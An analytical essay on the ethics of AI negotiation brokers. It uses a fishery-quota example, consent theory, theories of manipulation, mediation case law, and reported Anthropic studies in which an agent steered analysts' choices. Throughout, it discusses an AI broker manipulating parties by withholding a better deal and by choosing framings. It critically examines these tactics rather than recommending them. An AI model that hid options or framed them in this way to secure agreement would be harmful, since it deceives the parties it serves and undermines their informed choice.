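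Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything. The hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while Google Maps gives a driver who ignores its advice a new route from their current location. She describes three feedback loops that make this possible. The software adjusts the choices it offers in response to the person's behaviour, sends data back to whoever designed those choices, and adjusts them again based on trends across the population.

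A broker that talks with both sides could do all of this, and the effect on the right to refuse is troubling. Suppose the parties can divide the quota as finely as they like and South turns down 3.5. The broker now knows that 3.5 was too little, so it can offer 3.7, then 3.9, and stop at the first figure South accepts. If it has also brokered deals in a thousand other bays, it may know roughly where delegates like South's tend to give in. South would experience this as a series of concessions. Human negotiators have always been able to do the same thing, so the difference is one of degree, but Yeung is right that degree can matter. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while a change to one algorithm can affect millions of people at once. A single broker that served every fishery and always maximised the total would move quota toward the cheaper fleet in all of them.

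Hiding A goes further than the nudges that worried Yeung. People who use a search engine tend to look at only the first page or two of results, but they can open the others. According to figures Yeung cites, the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts a day to see and looked at 300, but could have scrolled on. South could not have found A by looking further.

### How far the replies go

The usual reply is that somebody has to draw up a menu. Yeung herself observes that people always choose from a limited set of options, which other people's actions keep changing. When someone takes the last seat at a bar, the next customer has to stand, and on the liberal view, which she goes on to criticise, nobody has grounds for complaint. Selection is also unavoidable in real negotiations. Ten issues with three possible settings each give 59,049 packages, too many for a delegate to read through.

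This reply refutes the simple complaint that the broker left something out. It does little to defend the broker in the bay, which had already found four good deals and could have listed them on half a page. The parties needed help getting from 59,049 packages to four, but they could have chosen among the four themselves. The flying club's members narrowed hundreds of thousands of fleets to a few hundred through their own discussions, so a broker doesn't have to make even the early cuts alone. Still, a long search gives a broker many chances to steer the result in ways that others couldn't easily check, and requiring it to list every deal it found does nothing about deals it deliberately avoided finding.

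Defenders also point out that South could have said no. The veto is worth a lot because the broker can't push South below 3, provided that South correctly understands what it would get without a deal. South can therefore end up at most 3 points worse off than under A. But those 3 points are everything South stood to gain from A, and the veto doesn't stop a broker from taking nearly all of them with an offer of 3.01.

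But a party with a veto can usually do more than refuse, so the reply is stronger than its critics tend to allow. South can ask whether there is anything better, make its own offer, or call North. Romer and Rosenthal expected that groups who lose from a proposer's monopoly would have good reason to try to break it, though organising might be very difficult. Two cooperatives on the same bay should find organising easier than thousands of voters would. This helps only if South suspects that a better deal exists, and the broker's silence about A makes South less likely to suspect it.

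The last reply is that a poor selection may be better than no broker. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, gives it some formal support. In his model, a seller and a buyer each know privately how much they value a good. An intermediary with no power to enforce anything proposes a price, and the trade goes ahead only if both accept. The intermediary earns a commission on the price, so it shares the seller's interest in a high one. Yamaguchi compares this with a market in which the seller makes the offer. In the best outcome of that market, the seller always asks the most that an eager buyer would pay. An intermediary who doesn't know the seller's valuation can sometimes be brought to propose a lower price, which makes a trade more likely. If the commission is small enough, the best achievable result with the biased intermediary has a higher expected total gain than the best result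 without one. If the commission is too large, the intermediary also proposes the high price every time, and the advantage disappears.

This is a good reason to let people use brokers that aren't perfectly impartial. It doesn't show that both sides gain, because the result concerns the total gain, not how AI brokers divide it in practice. Yamaguchi is also explaining why people use intermediaries whose bias everyone knows about, and South didn't know about any bias.

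The reply also compares having the broker only with having no broker. South got half a point more from D than it would have from no deal, and 2.5 points less than it would have from A. The comparison with no deal is the right one for deciding whether South should have hired a broker. But this broker could have offered A instead of D, and A would have ended the overfishing just as well.

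## The consent test: what agreeing to a brokered deal shows

South's delegates signed deal D, and nobody forced them or lied to them. Under the consent test, that might settle the matter, but people use "consent" to mean several things, and the signature shows only one of them.

| Kind of consent | What South says yes to | Did South give it? |
|---|---|---|
| To the deal | D, as the broker offered it | Yes |
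| To the procedure, in advance | The broker's way of finding and choosing deals | Only to having a broker |
| Afterwards | D, once South knows that the broker had also found A | Nobody has asked |
| Hypothetical | D, if someone had asked South under better conditions | It depends on the conditions |

Consent to the deal shows only that South preferred D to no deal.

Consent to the procedure can justify more, including a result that one side dislikes. Suppose the cooperatives hire the broker before anyone has compared costs, and each thinks it is as likely as the other to have the cheaper boats. They agree that the broker will pick the deal with the largest total. That rule leads to D, which gives 9 to the cheaper fleet and 3.5 to the other, so each side expects an average of 6.25, compared with 6 from an equal split. If South then turns out to have the more expensive boats, it has lost a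 gamble it had some reason to take. But if South already knew its boats were more expensive, it would have expected 3.5 from the same rule and probably would not have agreed to it. The players who delegated to the Pareto Mediator also consented to a procedure, since they opted in before the algorithm changed any moves.

Consent given after the deal can't authorize what the broker has already done. If South hears about A in the spring and doesn't mind, the broker was lucky. A later objection is also hard to interpret. South might complain only because fish prices fell, and it might have complained just as much if it had chosen D from a full list. A complaint about how the broker got the signature would be stronger evidence that the broker overrode South's choice.

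### What South would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent appeals to brokers because they don't have to ask anyone for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) criticized John Rawls's use of the idea in a 1973 article, "The Original Position". Rawls had argued for principles of justice on the grounds that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

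Dworkin imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. He also imagines a card game in which the players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw in the hand, but another, who is winning, refuses. Someone might tell the winner that, before the game, he would have agreed to a rule that such hands be thrown in. Dworkin thinks that this is really a way of saying that the rule is fair, and that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to that claim.

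If a broker defends D by saying that South would have accepted the largest-total rule before anyone knew the costs, it is in the same position as the painting's buyer. The figure of 6.25 may help show that the rule is fair, but then the broker has to argue for the rule's fairness and answer people who think equal gains are fairer.

David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017). He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on your own affairs, and non-alienation is having a life that fits your own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent doesn't give people sovereignty, because working out what someone would have decided isn't the same as letting them decide. But it can matter for non-alienation. If two treatments for an unconscious patient are equally good medically,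 the fact that she would have chosen one of them seems to count in its favour.

Enoch disagrees with Dworkin here, because the treatments are equally fair and have the same medical benefit, yet what the patient would have wanted still makes a difference. That doesn't justify the broker's showing South only D, since it could have asked South's delegates, who were conscious and in the next room. Enoch's point is more useful for decisions that nobody could put to the parties, such as which of 59,049 possible packages to examine first. If the broker knows that South's members would never sell their boats, it does better to skip the packages that require them to.

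### Coercion, deception and manipulation

Even an actual yes shows little if the broker got it improperly. A broker coerces a party by threatening to make refusal worse for it than it would otherwise be. If South refuses D, it gets 3, which it would have had anyway, so D is an offer. The broker would be making a threat if it added that it would publicly blame South for wrecking the talks. South's bad alternative makes South easy to exploit, but the broker didn't create that alternative.

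A broker can deceive people into agreeing by giving them a false belief. If the broker falsely says that North will accept only D, South's consent rests on a lie. Offering D without comment isn't a lie. But if the delegates ask whether there is anything better and the broker replies that D has the largest total, the reply is true, yet they may well conclude that no deal is better for South.

Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree most about cases like this one, where the broker says only true things but chooses which ones to say.

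Robert Noggle's "Manipulative Actions" (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have correct settings. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move the levers away from the settings the manipulator thinks are right for that person. A broker manipulates South if it thinks A is relevant to South's decision but leaves it out so that South won't think of holding out. If it instead leaves A out because it sincerely believes, even mistakenly, that A would only confuse the delegates, that isn't manipulation. The answer therefore depends on what the broker believes, which is awkward when the broker is software. It may be easier to ask what the people who configured the broker believed.

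"Online Manipulation" (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. South relied on the broker to tell it which deals were possible, and the broker used that reliance without South's knowledge. On this definition, the broker could have avoided manipulating South by telling it, in one sentence, that it had found other deals and was showing only the one with the largest total. South might still have signed D, but it would have known to ask about the other deals.

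Michael Klenk thinks manipulation needn't be hidden. In "(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless" (2021), he argues that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps people see the reasons that bear on their choice. A broker that tries out several true descriptions of D and keeps whichever gets the most signatures would be manipulating people on this account, even if it announced the practice on its website.

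Klenk's account seems to fit AI brokers best, because a system trained to close deals can be indifferent to South's reasons without anyone having planned to mislead South. The account may also be too broad. A broker might list all four deals only because full lists get more signatures. That broker would be just as indifferent to South's reasons, even though South would have everything it needed to decide.

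On all three accounts, the broker that hid A because it knew South would hold out for it acted wrongly. The accounts differ once the broker admits to being selective, and whether that admission is enough depends mostly on whether South can act on it.

### What mediators owe the parties

The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, issued by three American professional bodies in 2005, start from the principle of self-determination. Under this principle, the parties must consent to the procedure as well as to the deal. The standard, reprinted in Colorado Lawyer's *The Benefits of Promoting Party Self-Determination in Mediation* (2022), requires that nobody force the parties to decide and that each of them make "free and informed choices" about both the mediation and its result. They may exercise this right when they choose the mediator, design the process, take part or withdraw, and settle.

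The consent test can't require mediators to have no influence, because influencing people is most of their job. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, who described steering people by persuasion and trust because they can't impose anything. Thirteen of them met each side privately, partly to ask questions that would be hard to ask in front of the other side. One would ask a party whether he could pay what he was promising. That question may well change the outcome, but it does so by pointing to a good reason for changing it.

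In *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (Stevenson 2001), a Florida appeals court decided what should happen when a mediator goes too far. Kalliope and David Valchine had been divorcing for at least a year and a half when a court sent them to mediation in August 1999. Both had lawyers with them. The mediator went back and forth between two rooms for seven or eight hours, and the couple signed a 23-page agreement covering alimony, bank accounts, pensions and the frozen embryos left from their fertility treatment. It stated that the wife wanted the embryos but had "reluctantly agreed" to let her husband dispose of them. A month later she asked the court to set the agreement aside.

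She testified that the mediator had told her the judge would never give her the embryos, that he would report to the judge that the talks had failed because of her, and that she could sign and still protest the terms at the final hearing. She said he put the husband's pensions at only about $200 a month and the cost of fighting for them at $70,000 or more, though neither of them knew what the pensions were worth. Near the end he gave everyone five minutes to finish, because his daughter was leaving for law school. She said she would have gone to trial if the mediator had told her the fees might be as low as $15,000.

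If all this happened, it included a threat and probably some false statements. But the husband had done nothing wrong, and under Florida's general rule, pressure from a third party doesn't undo a contract between two others. Such a rule makes sense because the other side may have relied on the deal in good faith. If the broker tricked South into signing D, cancelling D also takes away what North honestly bargained for.

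The court made an exception. It held that a court-appointed mediator is "no ordinary third party" but in effect the court's agent, and that it would be unconscionable to enforce an agreement that such a mediator got by coercion or other improper tactics. It did not find that the wife's story was true. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the mediator had substantially violated the rules for mediators and whether the violation had led to the settlement.

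The wife lost, as Stevenson recounts in *Vitakis v. Valchine* (2008). The trial court found no misconduct or duress, and the appeals court affirmed in 2006. When the husband then asked for the embryos, the wife answered that he had changed his mind during the appeals and had said she could have them. The agreement allowed changes only in writing, so the court enforced it.

Tetunic (2018), in *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker*, adds that Florida's disciplinary board for mediators reprimanded the man anyway. It found clear and convincing evidence that he had given his own opinion of how the court would decide the case and what would happen to the embryos, which the rules forbade. This fits awkwardly with the trial court's ruling, though the board only had to decide whether he had broken a rule, not whether the agreement should stand. It seems right to keep those questions separate, because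 a broker can deserve punishment for how it treated South even if there is good reason to leave the deal in place.

The Florida decision covers only court-ordered mediation. Elsewhere, Tetunic reports, judges usually treat a mediated agreement like any other contract, and they are reluctant to set it aside if the unhappy party had a lawyer. In a Texas case, the parents of a boy shot dead by a police officer settled their claim after a mediator told them about forty times, by their lawyer's estimate, that they had no chance. A state court enforced the agreement. A Tennessee mother did get her child-support agreement set aside, but the "mediator" was a friend of the father who had pretended to be connected with the court, and the father knew about at least some of the pretence.

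South would probably have a weak case under rules like these. Florida's ban on misrepresentation covers mediators who knowingly misstate a material fact, and the broker misstated nothing. South could argue more strongly that the broker breached a mediator's duty to help the parties reach "informed" decisions, since a choice between D and nothing is hard to call informed when A was available. But no court appointed the broker, so even a good argument might lead only to a reprimand.

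Some research suggests that parties who help shape a deal are more likely to keep it. Colorado Lawyer describes a study from the early 1990s in which researchers sat in on 72 community mediations in New York and telephoned the parties four to eight months later. Agreements lasted better when the parties had worked on the problem together and felt heard. Neither reaching an agreement nor how good it looked at the time predicted how things went later. In 130 custody cases in Maryland, parents felt more hopeless after mediation if the mediator had spent more time with each side alone. These are correlations, and mediators may be more likely to keep people apart in the worst disputes.

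Colorado Lawyer's experiment randomly assigned participants, most of them lawyers, to read one of two stories about a client called Saul, who settles a dispute over a home remodelling job. In one story, he chooses to mediate, hears the strengths and weaknesses of his case, and feels free to refuse. In the other, the court orders mediation, the mediator mentions only the weaknesses, and Saul feels pressured. Readers of the first story thought better of everyone involved and expected the settlement to hold up better. Because the stories differ in several ways, the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It also measured what professionals expect of Saul, not how real clients behave.

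### Signed mandates for AI agents

If an AI negotiates for someone, a signed document could record what that person agreed to in advance. In October 2026 several outlets, drawing on the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026), reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had looked into this. According to one of them, NDTV Profit, a digitally signed document would verify the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent has to follow.

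The idea of a signed document is thinly sourced. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* attributes it to one person close to the company. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* also attributes it to a source other than the two people who described Anthropic's talks with law firms. Anthropic declined to comment. At most, the company has explored the idea.

Clubic compares this old legal idea to the *mandat* in French civil law, by which one person authorizes another to act in their name, but only within set terms. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. In both cases the agent works for one side, whereas the broker in the bay works between two. A mandate would help South if South sent its own agent to deal with the broker.

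How much the mandate helped would depend on its terms. If it required the agent to accept any deal worth more than 3 points, the agent would sign D, and South could hardly complain that the agent had exceeded its authority. If it required the agent to ask for every deal the broker had found and to check back before signing, South would hear about A unless the broker lied. Anthropic is reportedly also considering how often an agent should check back with its user. Frequent checks give people more chances to consent to the deal itself, instead of leaving nearly everything to the mandate.

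A signature also doesn't show that the agent has understood its client. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an agent that had chatted with someone about books for five minutes agreed with that person on which of two books was better in 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggested testing for this understanding. Such a test would be a useful addition because a mandate can be authentic and still leave out most of what the client cares about.

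### When the wording produces the yes

Now suppose the broker hides nothing. South sees all four deals, North will agree only to B, and South's answer depends on how the broker describes it. If the broker says B brings South one point more than no deal, South accepts. If it says B brings two points less than the equal split, South refuses. Both descriptions are true. If South's yes justifies using the first description, its no should equally justify using the second. The broker therefore can't use South's consent to choose between the descriptions, because each one produces the answer that would seem to justify it.

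Experts can be moved in this way too. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports an experiment that Anthropic researchers published on 27 October 2026. Fifty professional data analysts used an AI agent to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. They made four choices between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity per hectare or per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. When an analyst had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60 per cent of cases.

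Asking the analysts afterwards would not have fixed this, because when they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 per cent mentioned where the arguments came from. The researchers had deliberately made the agent's preferences stronger than usual, and the options were close enough that a reasonable person could have chosen either. The analysts who worked with the AI were also faster and made fewer serious mistakes. Still, a coin toss decided most of these choices, and the analysts would probably have said they agreed with the result.

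The best reply is that South can consent to the broker's methods before the broker uses them. South might say that its delegates dither, that it wants the broker to present deals in whatever way gets them to decide, and that it accepts the risk of sometimes settling for less. People hire personal trainers on similar terms. If South means this, the broker doesn't seem to override South by doing what South asked.

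But someone also had to word that first agreement. If the broker wrote it, the broker's framing may have influenced South's decision to consent to being framed. An even earlier agreement would have the same problem.

Despite this regress, South can consent in answer to a framed question, as long as its answer would have been the same under the other fair wordings. To check this, someone can ask South's members twice. In one version, the members read that the largest-total rule gives each side more on average. In the other, which a sceptical skipper might write, they read that the rule could leave South with 3.5 when an equal split would have given it 6. If they say yes to both, the wording didn't produce their answer.

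Such a check is practical for a one-page agreement about procedure, but not for every message a broker sends during a week of talks. The main advantage of prior consent is that it rests mostly on one question, which people can examine slowly, with advice, before the season opens.

However, South's agreement covers only what the broker described, so asking the broker to find a good deal doesn't permit it to hide a better one. Agreement also counts for less if South had no other broker to turn to, or can't leave once it sees how this one works. Some parties will fail the check. If South's members accept the rule under one description and reject it under the other, asking them again won't settle which answer to use, and the broker needs a reason besides their consent for preferring one description.

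## The outcome test: better for everyone by whose measure

One such reason is that the parties will do better under it. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that people who arrange other people's choices should aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares a good arrangement to a GPS device, which only finds the way to the destination the driver picks.

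One of his examples is Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. The university starts enrolling everyone automatically and lets anyone leave. Edna stays in and is glad. A broker who moves North and South from 3, 3 to 6, 6 does much the same, because both wanted to stop overfishing beforehand and both are pleased afterwards.

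The standard suits deals like this well. The broker doesn't need its own theory of what is good for a fishing village, and it doesn't have to weigh one side's gain against the other's loss, since neither side loses. But somebody still has to decide which of South's judgments to use, what to compare the deal with, and whether to ask South before or after the talks.

### Which of South's judgments counts

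Suppose South's delegates tell the broker on Monday that they will never accept a deal that gives North more than twice as much as South. On Friday they sign D, which gives North 9 and South 3.5. Their expressed preference, which is what they said they wanted, was against D, but their revealed preference, which economists infer from people's choices, was for it. Their reflective preference is what they would want after thinking with all the facts, and nobody has observed that. They might conclude that Monday's rule was only pride, or that they signed on Friday because they were tired.

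In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) proposes that regulators start by respecting people's choices about their own affairs, provided the choosers have enough information and are sufficiently free from bias. Even then, evidence that a choice will make someone's life go worse can outweigh the choice. South's signature wouldn't meet the information condition, because South didn't know about A.

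The economist Robert Sugden objects to planners who try to work out what people "really" prefer. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he discusses Sunstein's example of Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. Thomas has it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but not if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein assumes Thomas will be content either way, but Sugden points out that Thomas might read a medical website just before the operation, see the risks described the other way, and wish he had refused. Because Thomas's judgment depends on the wording, the doctor can't use that judgment to choose the wording. A broker has the same difficulty with the two descriptions of deal B.

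Many behavioural economists try to avoid this problem by removing the effects of error from people's choices and treating what remains as their true preferences. In *The community of advantage*, Sugden (2019) argues that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that ordinary psychology distorts. He finds no satisfactory evidence for such an agent.

But some choices are plainly mistakes. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* discusses Norma, who picks a yellow box because she misremembers what is in it, and who would have picked the red one if she had looked inside. Sugden allows that there may be nothing wrong with correcting a choice like hers. The same would apply to South if its delegates had mistaken North's column of the table for their own.

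Sugden is less willing to correct people who misunderstand compound interest. An adviser can describe the same investment as $100 that becomes $200 in ten years, or as $100 that earns about 7.2 per cent a year for ten years. In an experiment he criticises, researchers asked people how much such investments were worth to them now. When people who misunderstood compound interest valued the two descriptions differently, the researchers treated the answer about the final sum as correct. Sugden replies that investment firms use both descriptions and neither is more correct. His objection seems weaker here than in Thomas's case, because many of these people would probably say they had made a mistake once someone showed them that $100 earning 7.2 per cent a year grows to about $200 in ten years.

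That would satisfy Sugden's own condition that people must acknowledge their error before anyone designs a policy to correct it. Most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator that makes the important clauses stand out. Sunstein also supports fuel-economy rules for new cars, arguing that buyers give too little attention to running costs even when these are on the label. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves think they make this mistake.

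How often people admit to such errors is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is poor. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden replied that this set the bar very low, and that the question nudged people by first telling them that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count people who take up ways of restraining themselves. Customers of one British betting firm, which had 2.7 million online users, were using a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. At that rate, they would lock fewer than 6 per cent of accounts in a year.

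Sugden wants policy to widen people's opportunities instead. His principle is, roughly, that people should have as much opportunity as possible to make any voluntary transactions they might want with each other. He addresses his advice to the people themselves rather than to a planner acting on their behalf. A broker who followed this principle would list A, B, C and D, help the two sides carry out whichever one they agreed on, and form no view about South's true preferences.

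Sunstein replies that welfare, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have, matters most, and that voluntary exchange is not self-justifying. Sunstein (2021), in *Voluntary agreements*, adds that when the parties to an agreement lack information or suffer from biases, there is reason to help them, potentially with nudges, mandates or bans. He accepts that this is paternalism, though mild, and thinks many cases are as easy as Edna's. Sugden complains that this reply treats people's errors as too obvious to need a definition.

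Sunstein could object to hiding A because South lacked information, and Sugden because it lost an opportunity. They differ more over how to describe B once South has seen everything. Sugden's principle doesn't help the broker choose a description, since both leave the same deals open. For cases like this, Sunstein suggests finding out what informed people select when they choose actively. The broker could look at what similar cooperatives chose after reading both descriptions side by side. That would be a better guide than the broker's own guess, though South may differ from most cooperatives.

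### What to count the gain from

We also have to measure a gain from some starting point, and the no-deal outcome is only one candidate. Suppose North threatens to fish through the spawning season unless South signs. Carrying out the threat would hurt North too, leaving it with 2 and South with 1. Suppose also that a court would uphold South's old fishing rights, giving South a season worth 5 and North one worth 4, and that a fair share is 6 each.

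| Starting point | North, South | Deals that leave neither side worse off |
|---|---|---|
| North carries out its threat | 2, 1 | A, B, C and D, and even a new deal worth 10 to North and 2 to South |
| Both overfish | 3, 3 | A, B, C and D |
| The court upholds South's rights | 4, 5 | A and C |
| Each side has a fair share | 6, 6 | Only A, which is no gain for either |

If the broker measures gains from the threat, the new deal looks one point better for South, although it is worse for South than the free-for-all. North could then make almost any deal pass the test by threatening something worse. If the broker measures gains from a fair share instead, the test rejects everything except A, but only because somebody had already decided that 6 each was fair.

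The legal right is harder to deal with. If South could easily go to court, it could count on 5 without a deal and would turn down D by itself. But if South can't afford the lawyers, D gives it half a point more than it would actually get without a deal, and 1.5 points less than the law says it should get.

In Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes not to beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick thought the comparison should be with whichever of these the recipient would prefer. This gives the right answer for the slave, but it is harder to apply when two cooperatives disagree about what each is owed.

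*Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) notes that economists often rely on the principle that people should be free to make voluntary contracts, but say little about what makes a contract voluntary. Sugden faces the same question because his approach depends on mutual benefit. He says that people measure this benefit from a baseline that changes over time and that no abstract principle of fairness can justify. He may be right about how markets keep people's support, but a changing baseline gives the parties a reason to shift it in their favour. If a broker measures benefit from recent catches, a fleet can improve its position by overfishing before the talks begin. The EU fishing industry complained that the mackerel agreement rewarded overfishing.

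For most deals, the broker should probably measure each side's gain from what that side would get without an agreement, leaving out anything that one side threatens only to get better terms. It should also tell South about any rights that South might be able to enforce. Otherwise the broker may be measuring South's gain from 3 only because South doesn't know it could get 5.

### Asking before or after the talks

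Brokering can also change what people want, so their answers may depend on when somebody asks. Sunstein imagines that Mary's health plan is chosen for her by default. She has no preference beforehand, but afterwards she prefers whichever plan she was given, whether it is the cheap Bronze plan or the expensive Gold one. Sunstein concedes that his standard doesn't determine which of the two should be the default, though it would still rule out a plan that she disliked.

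*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* reports some data on changes of this kind. In its first experiment, 38 students prepared for a negotiation in which each played one of three roommates arguing about chores, quiet hours and guests. The other two roommates were fictional. Each student talked in private for eight to ten minutes, 20 with an AI and 18 with a human mediator. They rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the talk. The shifts mentioned earlier come from these ratings, which rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators.

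The AI had instructions to ask questions and avoid suggesting specific outcomes, so if it caused the rise, it did so without recommending a deal. Sugden quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as it seems while you are thinking about it, which could explain why ratings rose with the AI. But ratings fell among the students whom human mediators prepared for the same dispute, so thinking about the issues can't be the whole explanation.

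In the same experiment, the AI estimated the students' preferences and attitudes more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. A broker might therefore measure people's wants accurately and change those wants in the same conversation.

The evidence for such a change is weak. The groups were small, the dispute was invented, and the researchers don't report a significance test for the difference between the two shifts. The groups may also have differed from the start, since students who later talked to a human already felt readier to stay true to their principles (4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.60). Nobody went on to negotiate, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would have affected a deal. If every issue became more important by the same amount, a student might hold out longer without changing her mind about which trades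 were worth making.

The researchers saw the rise as a bad sign, but a broker can't use the outcome test to tell which change is an improvement. A roommate who comes to care less about quiet hours will be happier with a deal that gives her few of them. The mediator may have helped her see the matter in proportion, or may have talked her out of something she had good reason to want. A week of private talks might persuade South's delegates that 3.5 is the most they could have hoped for. They would then approve of D, though they would have rejected it before the talks.

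In *Unsettling the Self*, the law professor Andrew Mamo argues that mediation always shapes the parties to some degree. He objects to the usual understanding of self-determination as freedom from outside pressure, because it assumes that the parties arrive as fairly rational problem-solvers who know their own interests. In his view, mediators help to make them into such people. A mediator who asks two angry neighbours to brainstorm trades is using a kind of power, even if the neighbours welcome it, because they start to treat their quarrel as a problem to solve. So Mamo thinks an uncoerced settlement can be good for both sides without advancing their self-determination.

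He wants the parties and the mediator to work out together how to approach the dispute, with the parties free to question what the mediator assumes about them. He doesn't conclude that mediators should stop influencing people. Working it out together seems sensible for neighbours who have several evenings to talk. It would be harder for South if the season opened on Monday, or if it didn't notice that its aims were changing.

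A cautious broker could write down what South wants before the talks and ask again afterwards. Edna would choose the retirement plan both times, because she wanted it all along. If South approves of D only afterwards, someone other than the broker should find out why, since the broker has an interest in the answer. South may have learned that the fish stock is collapsing, which is a good reason to accept less. But if South has only heard many times that 3.5 is realistic, its approval is poor evidence that D serves it well.

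### Two readers and one book

Even if everyone agrees on the measure, the starting point and the time, a deal can make both parties better off and still take from each a decision that seems to be theirs alone. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed how this can happen, using the example of two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

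| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these odd preferences. Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy the book himself, and Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

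Suppose each man decides for himself whether to read the book. Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. Lewd decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. So Lewd reads the book. But both men would rather Prude read it, and under the Pareto principle, an outcome everyone prefers is better. The rankings go in a circle: Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading.

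Sen proved that the problem is general. No rule for ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and also give at least two people the final say over even one personal matter each.

A broker might propose a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both men would prefer that outcome to Lewd reading it. Sen doubts that this settles the matter. In later work, including *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that each man would be tempted to break the contract. Someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages, and such policing would itself threaten liberty. Sen also questions whether the men would want to sign, since Lewd may wish that Prude would read the book and still think that Prude's reading is none of his business.

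Sen's critics argue that he misdescribes liberty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treats rights as limits on what others may decide, not as part of a ranking of outcomes. Prude has the right to choose whether to read, and he may bargain that right away. Sugden similarly defines a person's protected sphere by the choices open to him, whatever his neighbours would like him to do. On this view, the contract is an exercise of liberty, and forbidding it would override the choices of two adults who know what they want.

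The critics have the better case when Prude and Lewd think of the contract themselves and can get out of it. Their answer is weaker when a broker goes looking for such deals. An AI that searches for joint gains across everything the parties care about could easily find that one roommate would do all the cleaning if another stopped seeing her boyfriend. Both might accept, but neither had thought of the boyfriend as something to bargain over until the broker suggested it, and the suggestion may be hard to forget even if they refuse. A broker can avoid most of this by proposing trades only on matters that the parties themselves have put up for negotiation.

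### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

European law already makes the outcome part of its test for manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

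The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) explain these conditions. A provider doesn't need to have intended the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

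One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and quit smoking. Some users feel discomfort and stress as they quit, but the Commission says the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs this. So even a hidden influence can fall outside the ban if it does people good. The Commission measures that good by health, however, and a smoker who would rather have kept smoking might not think he is better off.

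A broker that hid A from South could therefore escape the ban even if a court found that it had distorted South's decision. D harmed South compared with A but not compared with no deal, and the article does not say which comparison to use. South has some reason to compare D with A, because the article refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and South would have held out for A if it had known about it. But a court might well decide that missing a larger gain isn't significant harm. South would have a much stronger case if the broker had manipulated it into a deal worth less than 3. The article also covers harm to people outside the deal, so the EU or Greenland could point to harm if a manipulated agreement among other states badly hurt their fishermen.

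A practice outside this ban can still be unlawful. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, for instance, forbids traders to leave out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision if the omission is likely to change what the consumer decides, whether or not it causes significant harm. Hiding A looks much more like a breach of that rule than of the ban, but the rule protects consumers, and a fishing cooperative negotiating its quota probably isn't one.

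## The publicity test: whether the steering could be disclosed

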